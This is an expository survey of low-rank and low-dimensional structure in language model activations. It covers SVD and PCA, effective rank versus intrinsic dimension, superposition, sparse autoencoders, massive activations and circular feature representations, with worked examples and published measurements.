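# Low-rank structure in language model representations, and whether features fit in low-dimensional subspaces

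## Activations, features and the different meanings of "low-rank"

A large language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, uses 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment at each stage of processing. Low-rank structure is the tendency of such data to need fewer dimensions than the model provides. For example, a table with 4,096 columns has low rank if every column is a mixture of the same few underlying columns. Low-rank structure is studied mostly in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. It matters there because people cannot inspect data in thousands of dimensions, but they can if the data fits in three.

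Researchers use "low-rank" to describe several things, including the full set of a model's activations, the representation of a single concept, and the change that further training makes to a model's weights. Evidence that one of these is low-rank is often not evidence that another is. Telling them apart requires a basic understanding of what a model computes and a little linear algebra.

### From tokens to activations

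Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network with a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in its embedding table. The vectors then pass through two alternating kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "it" can take on information about a noun earlier in the sentence. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix.

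Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If e is a token's embedding, and a₁, m₁, a₂, m₂ and so on are the outputs of successive attention and MLP layers, the residual stream after L pairs of layers is

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L.

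An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes for one token at one point in the network, whether in the residual stream or in the output of a single layer. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the residual stream vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each often handling only 64 or 128 dimensions. The output of such a head is confined to a subspace of at most that many dimensions, even if the residual stream has 4,096. Some low rank therefore comes from the architecture and is not evidence of what the model has learned. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing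 the model's behaviour. An individual coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### Features, directions and subspaces

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, or the arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one. The size of the projection of an activation x onto a direction u is how far x extends along u. It equals u·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where an activation with a large projection comes from an input that the model represents as very furry at that layer.

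Furriness is the feature here, and the arrow is its direction. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a topic, a date or a count. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three, without full confidence in any of them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in activations or to manipulate by changing them. Mathematical work can define features without reference to a model. For example, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text.

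A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Its dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to reach every point in it.

### Rank, principal components and projection

If activations had three dimensions instead of 4,096, four of them might be (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, −1), (−2, −2, 1) and (−2, −2, −1). Stacked as rows, they form a 4 × 3 matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions needed to write every row exactly. Here the first two entries of each row are equal, so every row is a multiple of (1, 1, 0) plus a multiple of (0, 0, 1), and the rank is two. The four points lie in a diagonal plane, even though all three coordinates vary.

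Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such directions for any matrix. The directions are perpendicular, and each has a singular value that measures how much of the data lies along it. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the four points, the singular values are about 5.66, 2 and 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from the data, then does the same calculation and orders the directions by how much the data vary along them. The average of the four points is already zero. Their variance is 8 along the diagonal direction and 1 along the third axis, so the first principal component accounts for about 89 per cent of the total variance.

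To project an activation x onto a subspace, let U be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Then Uᵀx lists the coordinates of x along those directions, and UUᵀx converts them back into the original space, giving the point in the subspace nearest to x. With both directions in U, the activation (3, 1, 1) has coordinates of about 2.83 and 1, and becomes (2, 2, 1). The projection discards (1, −1, 0), the part perpendicular to the plane. With only the first principal component in U, the four original points collapse into two, (2, 2, 0) and (−2, −2, 0). This keeps most of the variance, but it would remove a feature recorded in the third coordinate, such as whether a sentence was a question.

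A small change in the data can raise a matrix's exact rank. Changing the first point to (2.01, 1.99, 1) raises the rank to three, although the third singular value is only about 0.01. Real activations have many such small values, so *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) replaces exact rank with stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank of the four points is 1.125 and barely changes when the first point is moved. Most statements about low rank in real models are therefore about approximate low rank, in which a matrix of much smaller rank reproduces the data to a stated accuracy, and that accuracy matters as much as the rank.

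### Why a circle has one dimension and also two

Now put a circle in the space of 4,096 dimensions. Choose two perpendicular directions u and v, and let

x(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

as the angle θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. One number, the angle, locates any point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved set) is one. Yet no line contains the circle. A matrix of activations spaced evenly around it has rank two, with two equal singular values, and every other singular value is zero. Projection onto u alone keeps half the variance and merges the point at each angle θ with the point at −θ.

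Language models contain such shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at angle zero, projecting onto u would make Tuesday indistinguishable from Sunday, and Wednesday from Saturday. The researchers describe the weekday feature as linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in the sense that that subspace has more than one dimension.

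The gap between the two counts can be much wider. Adding a term cos 2θ along a third perpendicular direction and sin 2θ along a fourth gives a curve that still needs only one angle but has rank four. More terms of this kind can raise the rank to 4,096. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate symbols for the two numbers. The curve or surface for concept i, called its feature manifold, has dᵢ intrinsic coordinates and lies in a flat region of kᵢ dimensions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns that a clean shape in the first few principal components does not mean the rest are noise. The smaller components may be necessary to keep neighbouring values far enough apart.

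### How features share an activation

*Toy Models of Superposition* popularized the form of the linear representation hypothesis in which networks represent features as directions. If features with values z₁, z₂, … have directions a₁, a₂, …, the activation is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Circular representations of weekdays count against the strong version. Hardly any finding could refute the weak version, and Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state every such claim for a specific model, layer, feature and data set. To Olah, the important part of the hypothesis is that features combine by addition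 and grow stronger by scaling, not that they are one-dimensional. A circle can satisfy both the addition and scaling conditions.

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three, but when they were rarely active, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, the error that other active features add to the reading of one feature. Five directions spaced evenly around a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so one feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. Rare features are seldom active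 at the same time, and a non-linear step can filter out some of the error. Some interference persists in trained language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer, 256 dimensions wide, in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although that sequence never occurs in the training data.

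A linear probe is a linear function, b·x, that researchers train to read a feature from activations. Its accuracy can depend on how they define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-workers on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for white against black pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my" piece against "your" piece reached 99 per cent. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but researchers have to alter the activation and watch the output to find out whether the model uses it. The probe's direction also doesn't have to match the feature's own. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet both probes work perfectly because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

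Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require somebody to think of a feature in advance. An SAE is a network that rebuilds each activation x from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. It computes coefficients z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and returns zD, where the rows of D are the dictionary entries. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − zD‖² plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Using an SAE therefore assumes that few directions are active at a time, but not that there are few directions overall. Because each entry is a single direction, an SAE tends to represent a circle as a group of entries that point at different parts of it. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering dictionary entries with similar directions.

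### Six claims

With these terms in place, the claims that go under the name "low-rank" separate into six.

1. All activations together occupy few dimensions. The data are the activations at one point in the network over a large and varied body of text. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected ten million for each type of activation they studied. By effective rank, a soft count of the directions in use, attention outputs occupied about 60 per cent of the available dimensions and the residual stream around 90 per cent. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 60 per cent is still some 2,450, which is low only by comparison.

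2. A single concept occupies few dimensions. Only the part of each activation that varies with the concept counts, as with the two dimensions of the weekday circle.

3. A family of concepts shares few dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that studies of multidimensional "refusal" or "truthfulness" still describe one concept each, and that the geometry linking concepts people ordinarily consider distinct is a separate matter. A candidate for such a shared subspace comes from *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), which combines attention weights of the model Llama-2-7b into matrices that bring out either the meaning of words or the identity of tokens. Cutting these matrices to rank 256 did not reduce their accuracy.

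4. A task's computation uses few dimensions. Activations may contain a great deal else, but the model's answers on the task depend on a small subspace. *Talking Heads* reports that early layers in two language models pass features to later layers through low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, and singles out a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

5. The map from prompts to predictions has low rank. This matrix has a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation, and its entries come from the model's probabilities. No activation appears in it. For single next tokens the architecture already sets a ceiling: the scores are products of a 4,096-dimensional vector and a fixed matrix, so a table of scores has rank at most 4,096 however large the vocabulary. A claim worth testing has to go well below that ceiling, or concern longer continuations.

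6. Fine-tuning updates have low rank. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, and the claim concerns the difference between a weight matrix before and after it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) imposes the property by restricting each change to the product of two thin matrices.

### How one claim can hold while another fails

A three-dimensional example shows how most of these meanings differ. Suppose a model's activations have three entries. The first is +1 for formal text and −1 for informal, the second is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, and the third is +1 for past tense and −1 for present. If all eight combinations are equally common, the activations sit at the eight corners of a cube. Each concept occupies one dimension, but together they fill all three with equal variance, so PCA cannot drop a dimension without losing a third of the variance. A task that depends only on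 tense uses one dimension. If the model's predictions also depended only on tense, the table of predictions would have just two distinct rows, so its rank could not exceed two, even though the activations have rank three. A fine-tuning update that changed only the response to tense could have rank one. In the same way, 4,096 features can each be one-dimensional and together fill a 4,096-dimensional space.

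Superposition widens the gap. Three thousand circles, each in its own plane, would need 6,000 dimensions if no two planes overlapped, so in a space of 4,096 they have to overlap. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition for manifolds as the case where the kᵢ add up to more than the width of the space. Conversely, a low total rank does not imply a small number of features, since five features spread around a plane give activations of rank two.

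Having few directions active at a time is easily confused with having few directions in total. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, computes a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. These directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and may together span all of it, but only about 25 are meaningfully active at a time. The study defines "J-space" as the set of points that can be reached by combining such a small number of directions with positive coefficients. This set is a union of a vast number of cones, one for each possible choice of directions, rather than a subspace. The part of an activation that lies in it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance. PCA is poorly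 suited to finding J-space because it ranks directions by variance and returns a single flat subspace.

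## How many dimensions activations occupy

The first of the six claims is that a model's activations as a whole occupy few dimensions. Whether this is true depends heavily on how one counts dimensions. For models with 4,096 numbers per activation, published counts range from on the order of ten to more than 3,600. The models themselves differ much less than these counts do. Researchers have applied different measures to different text, and a handful of extreme values can completely change the result.

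### Four ways of counting

Three common measures of dimensionality use the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a matrix of activations, usually after subtracting the average activation. Each squared singular value, λᵢ = σᵢ², is proportional to the variance along the corresponding direction.

A variance threshold is the smallest number of principal components that together hold a chosen share of the variance, such as 90 or 99 per cent. The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is

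PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which equals k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Because the formula squares the variances, the largest ones dominate it. Effective rank gives the same answer in that simple case but treats small directions more generously. To compute it, one divides each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and takes the exponential of their entropy:

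erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose the activations have one singular value of 30 and ninety-nine of 1. The variances are then one 900 and ninety-nine 1s, for a total of 999, so a single direction holds 90 per cent of the variance. The participation ratio is 999² / (900² + 99), or about 1.2. The effective rank is about 58, because it is computed from the singular values rather than their squares, and the largest singular value is only 23 per cent of their sum of 129.

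| Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Components holding 90 per cent of the variance | 1 |
| Components holding 99 per cent of the variance | 91 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 58 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 2.2 |

The last row is included because some researchers use variances instead of singular values in the effective-rank formula. Both versions are called effective rank, but their results are not comparable. *Spectral Lens* (2026), which uses such spectra to diagnose problems in training, recommends reporting the whole spectrum or at least several summaries of it.

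Nearest-neighbour methods estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between activations rather than from the spectrum. The most popular, TwoNN, finds the two nearest neighbours of each activation and divides the larger distance by the smaller to get a ratio μ. In k dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power k, so when k is large, the second neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly around each activation, a share 1 − μ^(−k) of the ratios falls below any given μ. Half of them are below 2 on a line, below 1.41 on a plane and below 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Fitting k to the observed ratios gives the estimate n / Σ ln μᵢ, where n is the number of activations. The Levina–Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) and Gride use more distant neighbours in a similar way. All three methods use only small neighbourhoods,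 where a circle is almost a straight line, so they assign it one dimension.

### Attention outputs and the residual stream

The most thorough spectral measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who studied mainly the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using a large English collection of web pages, code and scientific papers. They centred the activations and calculated effective rank from the singular values. Out of 4,096 dimensions, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500 and the residual stream about 3,600. Across five separate sets of ten million tokens, the attention output's effective rank stayed within one dimension of 2,523.

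They found the same pattern at other layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and in GPT-2, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Some of their other measurements, all from middle layers, vary more. The percentages below are shares of each model's width.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
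| GPT-2, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia 160M, mixed English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

Wang and colleagues describe the low rank of attention outputs as universal, and attention outputs do have a much lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. In the last two rows, however, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. The narrow range of text might explain this result for code, but the Qwen3 4B measurement used the same broad mixture of text as most of the others.

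Variance can fall off more steeply than an effective rank of 60 per cent suggests. For example, if half of 4,096 directions have a singular value of 1 and the other half have 0.1, the first half accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, yet the effective rank is about 2,780, or 68 per cent of the total. In the real attention outputs, about a quarter of the singular values were below 1 per cent of the largest. None were that small in the MLP outputs or the residual stream.

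Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs to make its predictions. They kept only the n directions with the largest singular values, ran the rest of the model, and measured its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The score was

(L_zero − L_n) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Attention outputs needed 39.1 per cent of their dimensions to recover more than 99 per cent of the loss, which is about 1,600 directions. MLP outputs needed 95.3 per cent and the residual stream 96.9 per cent, or nearly 4,000. Zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything the model has computed so far, whereas zeroing one attention layer does far less damage. The 1 per cent left unrecovered is therefore a larger error for the residual stream, and it still needed more than twice as many directions. These counts do assume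 that one picks directions by variance. A subspace picked for its effect on predictions could be smaller.

Head size alone doesn't explain the low rank of attention outputs. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, for a total of 4,096, so the heads could fill the space if they wrote to separate parts of it. Their joined outputs, Z, pass through an output projection matrix W^O to give the attention output O = ZW^O. The variance of O along a direction e is the variance of Z along W^O e, multiplied by the squared length of W^O e, which separates the contribution of the heads from that of the matrix. By this calculation, the variance in the strongest directions comes largely from the heads, while W^O compresses the output further by shrinking directions that are already weak. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to overlap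 among the subspaces to which different heads write. The low rank is a practical problem for interpretability because sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs end up with many dictionary entries that never activate.

The residual stream occupies more dimensions partly because it still contains the token's original embedding. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) subtract the token and position embeddings, leaving only the layer outputs. Each output lies in the space spanned by the rows of that layer's final matrix. If the rows of all these matrices lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, so does what remains of the stream, however many dimensions the original stream occupied. They impose this condition during training so that computers in different places can exchange less data. This compressed the data by up to 99 per cent, and the models trained about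 as well as without compression. When the researchers confined the embeddings to the same subspace, the models performed worse.

Ordinary models appear to meet this condition less closely. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the stable rank of the final matrices fell sharply as they trained a two-billion-parameter model without the constraint, but stable rank, like the participation ratio, depends mainly on the strongest directions. The high effective rank of MLP outputs in most of Wang and colleagues' measurements suggests that a long tail of weaker directions remains. Models can learn under a tight constraint, but this is only weak evidence about the structure of unconstrained models.

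### Reports of far fewer dimensions

Other researchers have found much smaller numbers. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) applied PCA to the residual streams of six models with between 6 and 32 billion parameters. Thirty components accounted for between 40 and 90 per cent of the variance, depending on the model and task. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of six smaller models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19 and 22, or 1 to 3 per cent of the models' width, and the MLE estimates at the final layer were between 11 and 17.

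The same spectrum can produce both the PCA result and an effective rank near 90 per cent. Suppose 30 of 4,096 directions have equal large singular values and the rest have singular values of 1. If the 30 directions hold 60 per cent of the variance, their singular values are about 14, and the effective rank is about 3,490, or 85 per cent of the full width. Even if they hold 90 per cent of the variance, the effective rank is still about 2,470. It stays high because the remaining variance is spread over thousands of directions, which a list of the top 30 components leaves out.

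Different measures can therefore explain much of the disagreement over linear dimension, and the choice of text explains more of it. Lee and Vijayan used 200 prompts for each of six tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities. Every prompt had five worked examples in the same format, with the same markers for question and answer. The tokens of such prompts fall into a few repeated types, and they found that questions, separators and answers form distinct clusters along three of the components. A few directions can separate a few clusters, and those directions account for much of the variance when the text contains little else. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar effect with constrained prompts, where the part of the residual stream closely tied to the model's next prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions.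 The effect is milder for whole documents. In the table above, the residual stream of Qwen3 8B uses 3,140 dimensions on Chinese text and 2,000 on code.

Small samples also lower the estimated number of dimensions. After centring, n activations can't span more than n − 1 dimensions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) tests a corrected estimator on Llama 3 with 483 sentences per language, so an ordinary PCA of one language could find at most 482 of the 4,096 dimensions. Nearest-neighbour methods also suffer from small samples, because they need neighbours close enough for the surface between them to be nearly flat, and the number of points required grows very quickly with dimension. Mabrok used about 1,800 activations per layer. *Less is More* (2025), which applies TwoNN to small regions of activation space, uses 60,000 tokens and finds that the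 estimates stabilise as the amount of text increases, though they also depend on how many neighbours define a region.

### Massive activations and normalisation

Massive activations, which are single coordinates with extreme and nearly constant values, can have more effect than any of this. They occur at fixed positions in the vector, mostly for the first token or delimiters such as punctuation, and can be thousands of times larger than typical entries. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, which abruptly amplifies the first token's vector and makes it almost the same for every prompt. Attention heads in later layers attend heavily to that token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

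The fixed positions are surprising because the architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Elhage and co-workers attributed them in 2023 to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one giant token is enough to make a matrix of activations look low-rank. Put the tokens of one prompt in the rows of a matrix. Let M be the squared length of the first row and R the total squared length of the others. The square of the largest singular value is the most squared length that any one direction can capture. It must be at least as large as the amount along the first token's own direction, so

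σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α is the share of R that lies along that direction. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, M is 1,000,000 and R is 999. One direction then accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the total, even if the other tokens point in 999 different directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed this in six models on about 7,500 mathematics problems. When the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 or more, usually within the first few layers, the entropy of the spectrum collapsed. They then removed the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The middle layers had therefore looked nearly rank-one largely because of one token per prompt.

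Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream of a closely related model was close to full rank. They excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, which should remove giant vectors of this kind. Without that step, such vectors could greatly lower the effective rank. If 4,095 directions have equal singular values and one more holds 99.9 per cent of the variance, the effective rank falls to about 490. Excluding these tokens seems right when studying the range of things a model represents, since a vector that barely changes between prompts can't carry much information about them, but the tokens matter a great deal when studying how attention works.

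A transformer rescales each vector to a standard length before passing it to an attention or MLP layer, so raw lengths exaggerate the influence of tokens with very long vectors on those layers. Lee and Vijayan scaled every activation to length one before PCA, which removes this exaggeration but also discards any information in the lengths.

Centring, or subtracting the average activation, can matter just as much. In Pythia 6.9B, the average cosine similarity between final-token activations from different prompts is around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they all point the same way. If one scales such vectors to length one without centring them, the average direction alone accounts for about 80 per cent of their squared length. In Llama 3.1 8B the similarity is only about 0.2, so two models analysed without centring could appear very different for this reason alone.

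### What nearest-neighbour estimates measure

Curvature is the usual explanation for the gap between an intrinsic dimension of about 20 and a linear dimension in the thousands. A 20-dimensional surface can bend through thousands of dimensions, just as a one-dimensional curve can. On this view, both numbers are right because activations lie on a strongly curved surface of about 20 dimensions. No flat 20-dimensional subspace would then contain the activations, even if 20 coordinates are enough to tell them apart.

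Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, doubt that the low estimates of intrinsic dimension are right. On artificial data with a known dimension, the estimators TwoNN and MLE gave values that were too low, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Many researchers therefore treat the estimates as lower bounds and rely on comparisons between layers. Schulte and Rügamer reject these comparisons too. Nearly every component of a network is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Such a map can't increase the dimension of a set of points, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network, including the three language models they tested.

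This argument is weaker for language models than for image models. The theorem applies to everything that one layer passes to the next, which in a transformer means the vectors of all the tokens together, but researchers usually measure only the last token's vector in each prompt. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into that vector, so its dimension can increase from one layer to the next without violating the theorem. The underestimation on artificial data doesn't depend on this argument, and neither does the finding that, across layers, the estimates rose and fell almost exactly in step with the entropy of the variances, a measure closely related to effective rank. TwoNN and similar estimators may be measuring, at least in part, how evenly the variance is spread across linear directions rather than the number of coordinates on a curved surface.

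A model with a finite vocabulary and prompts of limited length can produce only a finite number of activations, and a finite set of points strictly has dimension zero. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They treat the estimate as the dimension a continuous surface would have if the points had come from one. This is a reasonable way to compare data sets, but it gives little reason to think that anyone could find 20 coordinates that reproduce a model's activations.

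### Linear and intrinsic dimension in larger models

The two kinds of dimension also scale differently with model size. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues measured both in Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 variable positions, each filled from a list of 50 words, and collected the last token's activation for 10,000 sentences at a time. The number of principal components needed for 99 per cent of the variance grew in proportion to the model's width, into the thousands, while the TwoNN estimate stayed on the order of ten. The same pattern held for ordinary text from The Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained.

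The experiment gives some evidence that TwoNN could have returned a larger number. When the researchers tied neighbouring words together, so that a sentence involved 3 independent choices instead of 12, the intrinsic dimension fell, and the difference settled at around 25 in trained models of several sizes. The estimator therefore responded to the variety of the sentences, but in a range where its known bias is smaller, so it could still miss growth at much higher dimensions.

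Shuffling the words of each sentence separated the measures further. The linear dimension increased, while the intrinsic dimension collapsed to a narrow range. Linear dimension also closely followed how poorly the text compressed with gzip, a program that detects repeated strings but not meaning. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues conclude from these results that linear dimension reflects the surface variety of text and intrinsic dimension reflects how meanings combine. The shuffling result fits that conclusion, but shuffled sentences are also unlike the training data, so a model may process them differently for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

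They also calculated the participation ratio but declined to interpret it. For ordinary sentences it was lower than the TwoNN estimate. This would be impossible if both were true dimensions, because a surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. Keeping as many components as the ratio suggested captured only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. As in the worked spectrum, a few strong directions had pulled the ratio far below the number of directions in use.

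### Changes from layer to layer

Researchers also disagree about which layers use the most dimensions. In all six models Mabrok studied, intrinsic dimension rises until the middle layers and then falls. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar rise and fall in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, both in intrinsic dimension and in the entropy of the variances. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with entropy lower across roughly the middle two-thirds of the network than at either end.

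The two groups built their matrices from different sets of tokens. Schulte and Rügamer used the last token from each of 10,000 prompts, so their spectrum describes how prompts differ. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used all the tokens of a single prompt, including the first, whose activation is very large. The two profiles are compatible because the middle layers can separate prompts along many directions while that token dominates each prompt's own spectrum. A claim that the middle layers compress information therefore needs to specify the data it applies to.

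The smallest number for a whole model measures sensitivity to small changes, not the space that activations occupy. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, to describe how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer affects its final state. From the first layer to the last, the Jacobian's effective rank was 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In Gemma, across 42 layers, it was 5.9. Activations can occupy a large space even if most small changes to them have little effect on the final state.

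The paper treats the result as an upper limit on how many independent features can pass through the network at once. The measurement doesn't establish such a limit, because this effective rank uses squared singular values, which give little weight to weaker directions. By the same formula, the worked spectrum has an effective rank of 2.2 even though all hundred directions carry something through. The result does show that the network amplifies a few directions much more strongly than the rest.

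### Changes during training

Training produces much of this structure. In the open model OLMo, the effective rank of the same first-to-last Jacobian fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million steps.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of last-token activations at the final layer of OLMo and Pythia models during training. They calculated it from variances and found three phases. The effective rank first collapsed, while the models produced repetitive text that made little use of context. It then grew by a factor of two or three, and later shrank again as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. Other layers went through the same phases. The error in predicting text fell steadily throughout.

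During the expansion, the models' predictions moved closer to the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on factual questions improved mostly during the later contraction. These are correlations over time, and many other things change as a model trains. The weaker directions still matter after the contraction. Keeping only the 50 strongest directions reduced OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 97 to 31 per cent.

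Other measurements of Pythia models also show a turning point early in training. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues saw intrinsic dimension fall sharply before about step 1,000 and then change course, just as scores on language tasks began to improve. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations, attention sinks and the valley of low entropy all emerged around the same step in two of the same models. Neither group tested whether one change causes the other. The intrinsic-dimension estimates use the last token of each sentence, so the first token's massive activations can't have distorted them directly.

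Later training also changes the effective rank, and whether it rises or falls depends on the method. Li and colleagues found that it rose when models were trained on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. It fell under reinforcement learning that rewarded answers which can be checked automatically, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and the models' answers became less varied.

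## Single concepts as curves and surfaces in a few dimensions

The effective rank of a whole model depends on everything in the text, but the claim that a single concept is low-dimensional concerns only the part of each activation that varies with that concept. In the best-studied cases, this part fits in two to eight dimensions. That is a tiny fraction of a model's width, but often more than seems necessary. For example, a position in a line of text is one number, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it in about six dimensions.

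### When a feature needs more than one dimension

One can describe any two-dimensional feature as a pair of one-dimensional ones, so the word "two-dimensional" means little without a test of whether the pair belongs together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent. Directions that each represent one breed of dog would never be active together, since a dog has only one breed.

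By this definition, a circle is a single, irreducible two-dimensional feature because it meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent. If the first, cos θ, is 0.5, the second, sin θ, must be 0.87 or −0.87. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because it produces the same circle. Both coordinates are also non-zero at almost every angle.

Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores: the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. They computed both for 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder entries from GPT-2 small. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined scores. The circles usually appeared in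 the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

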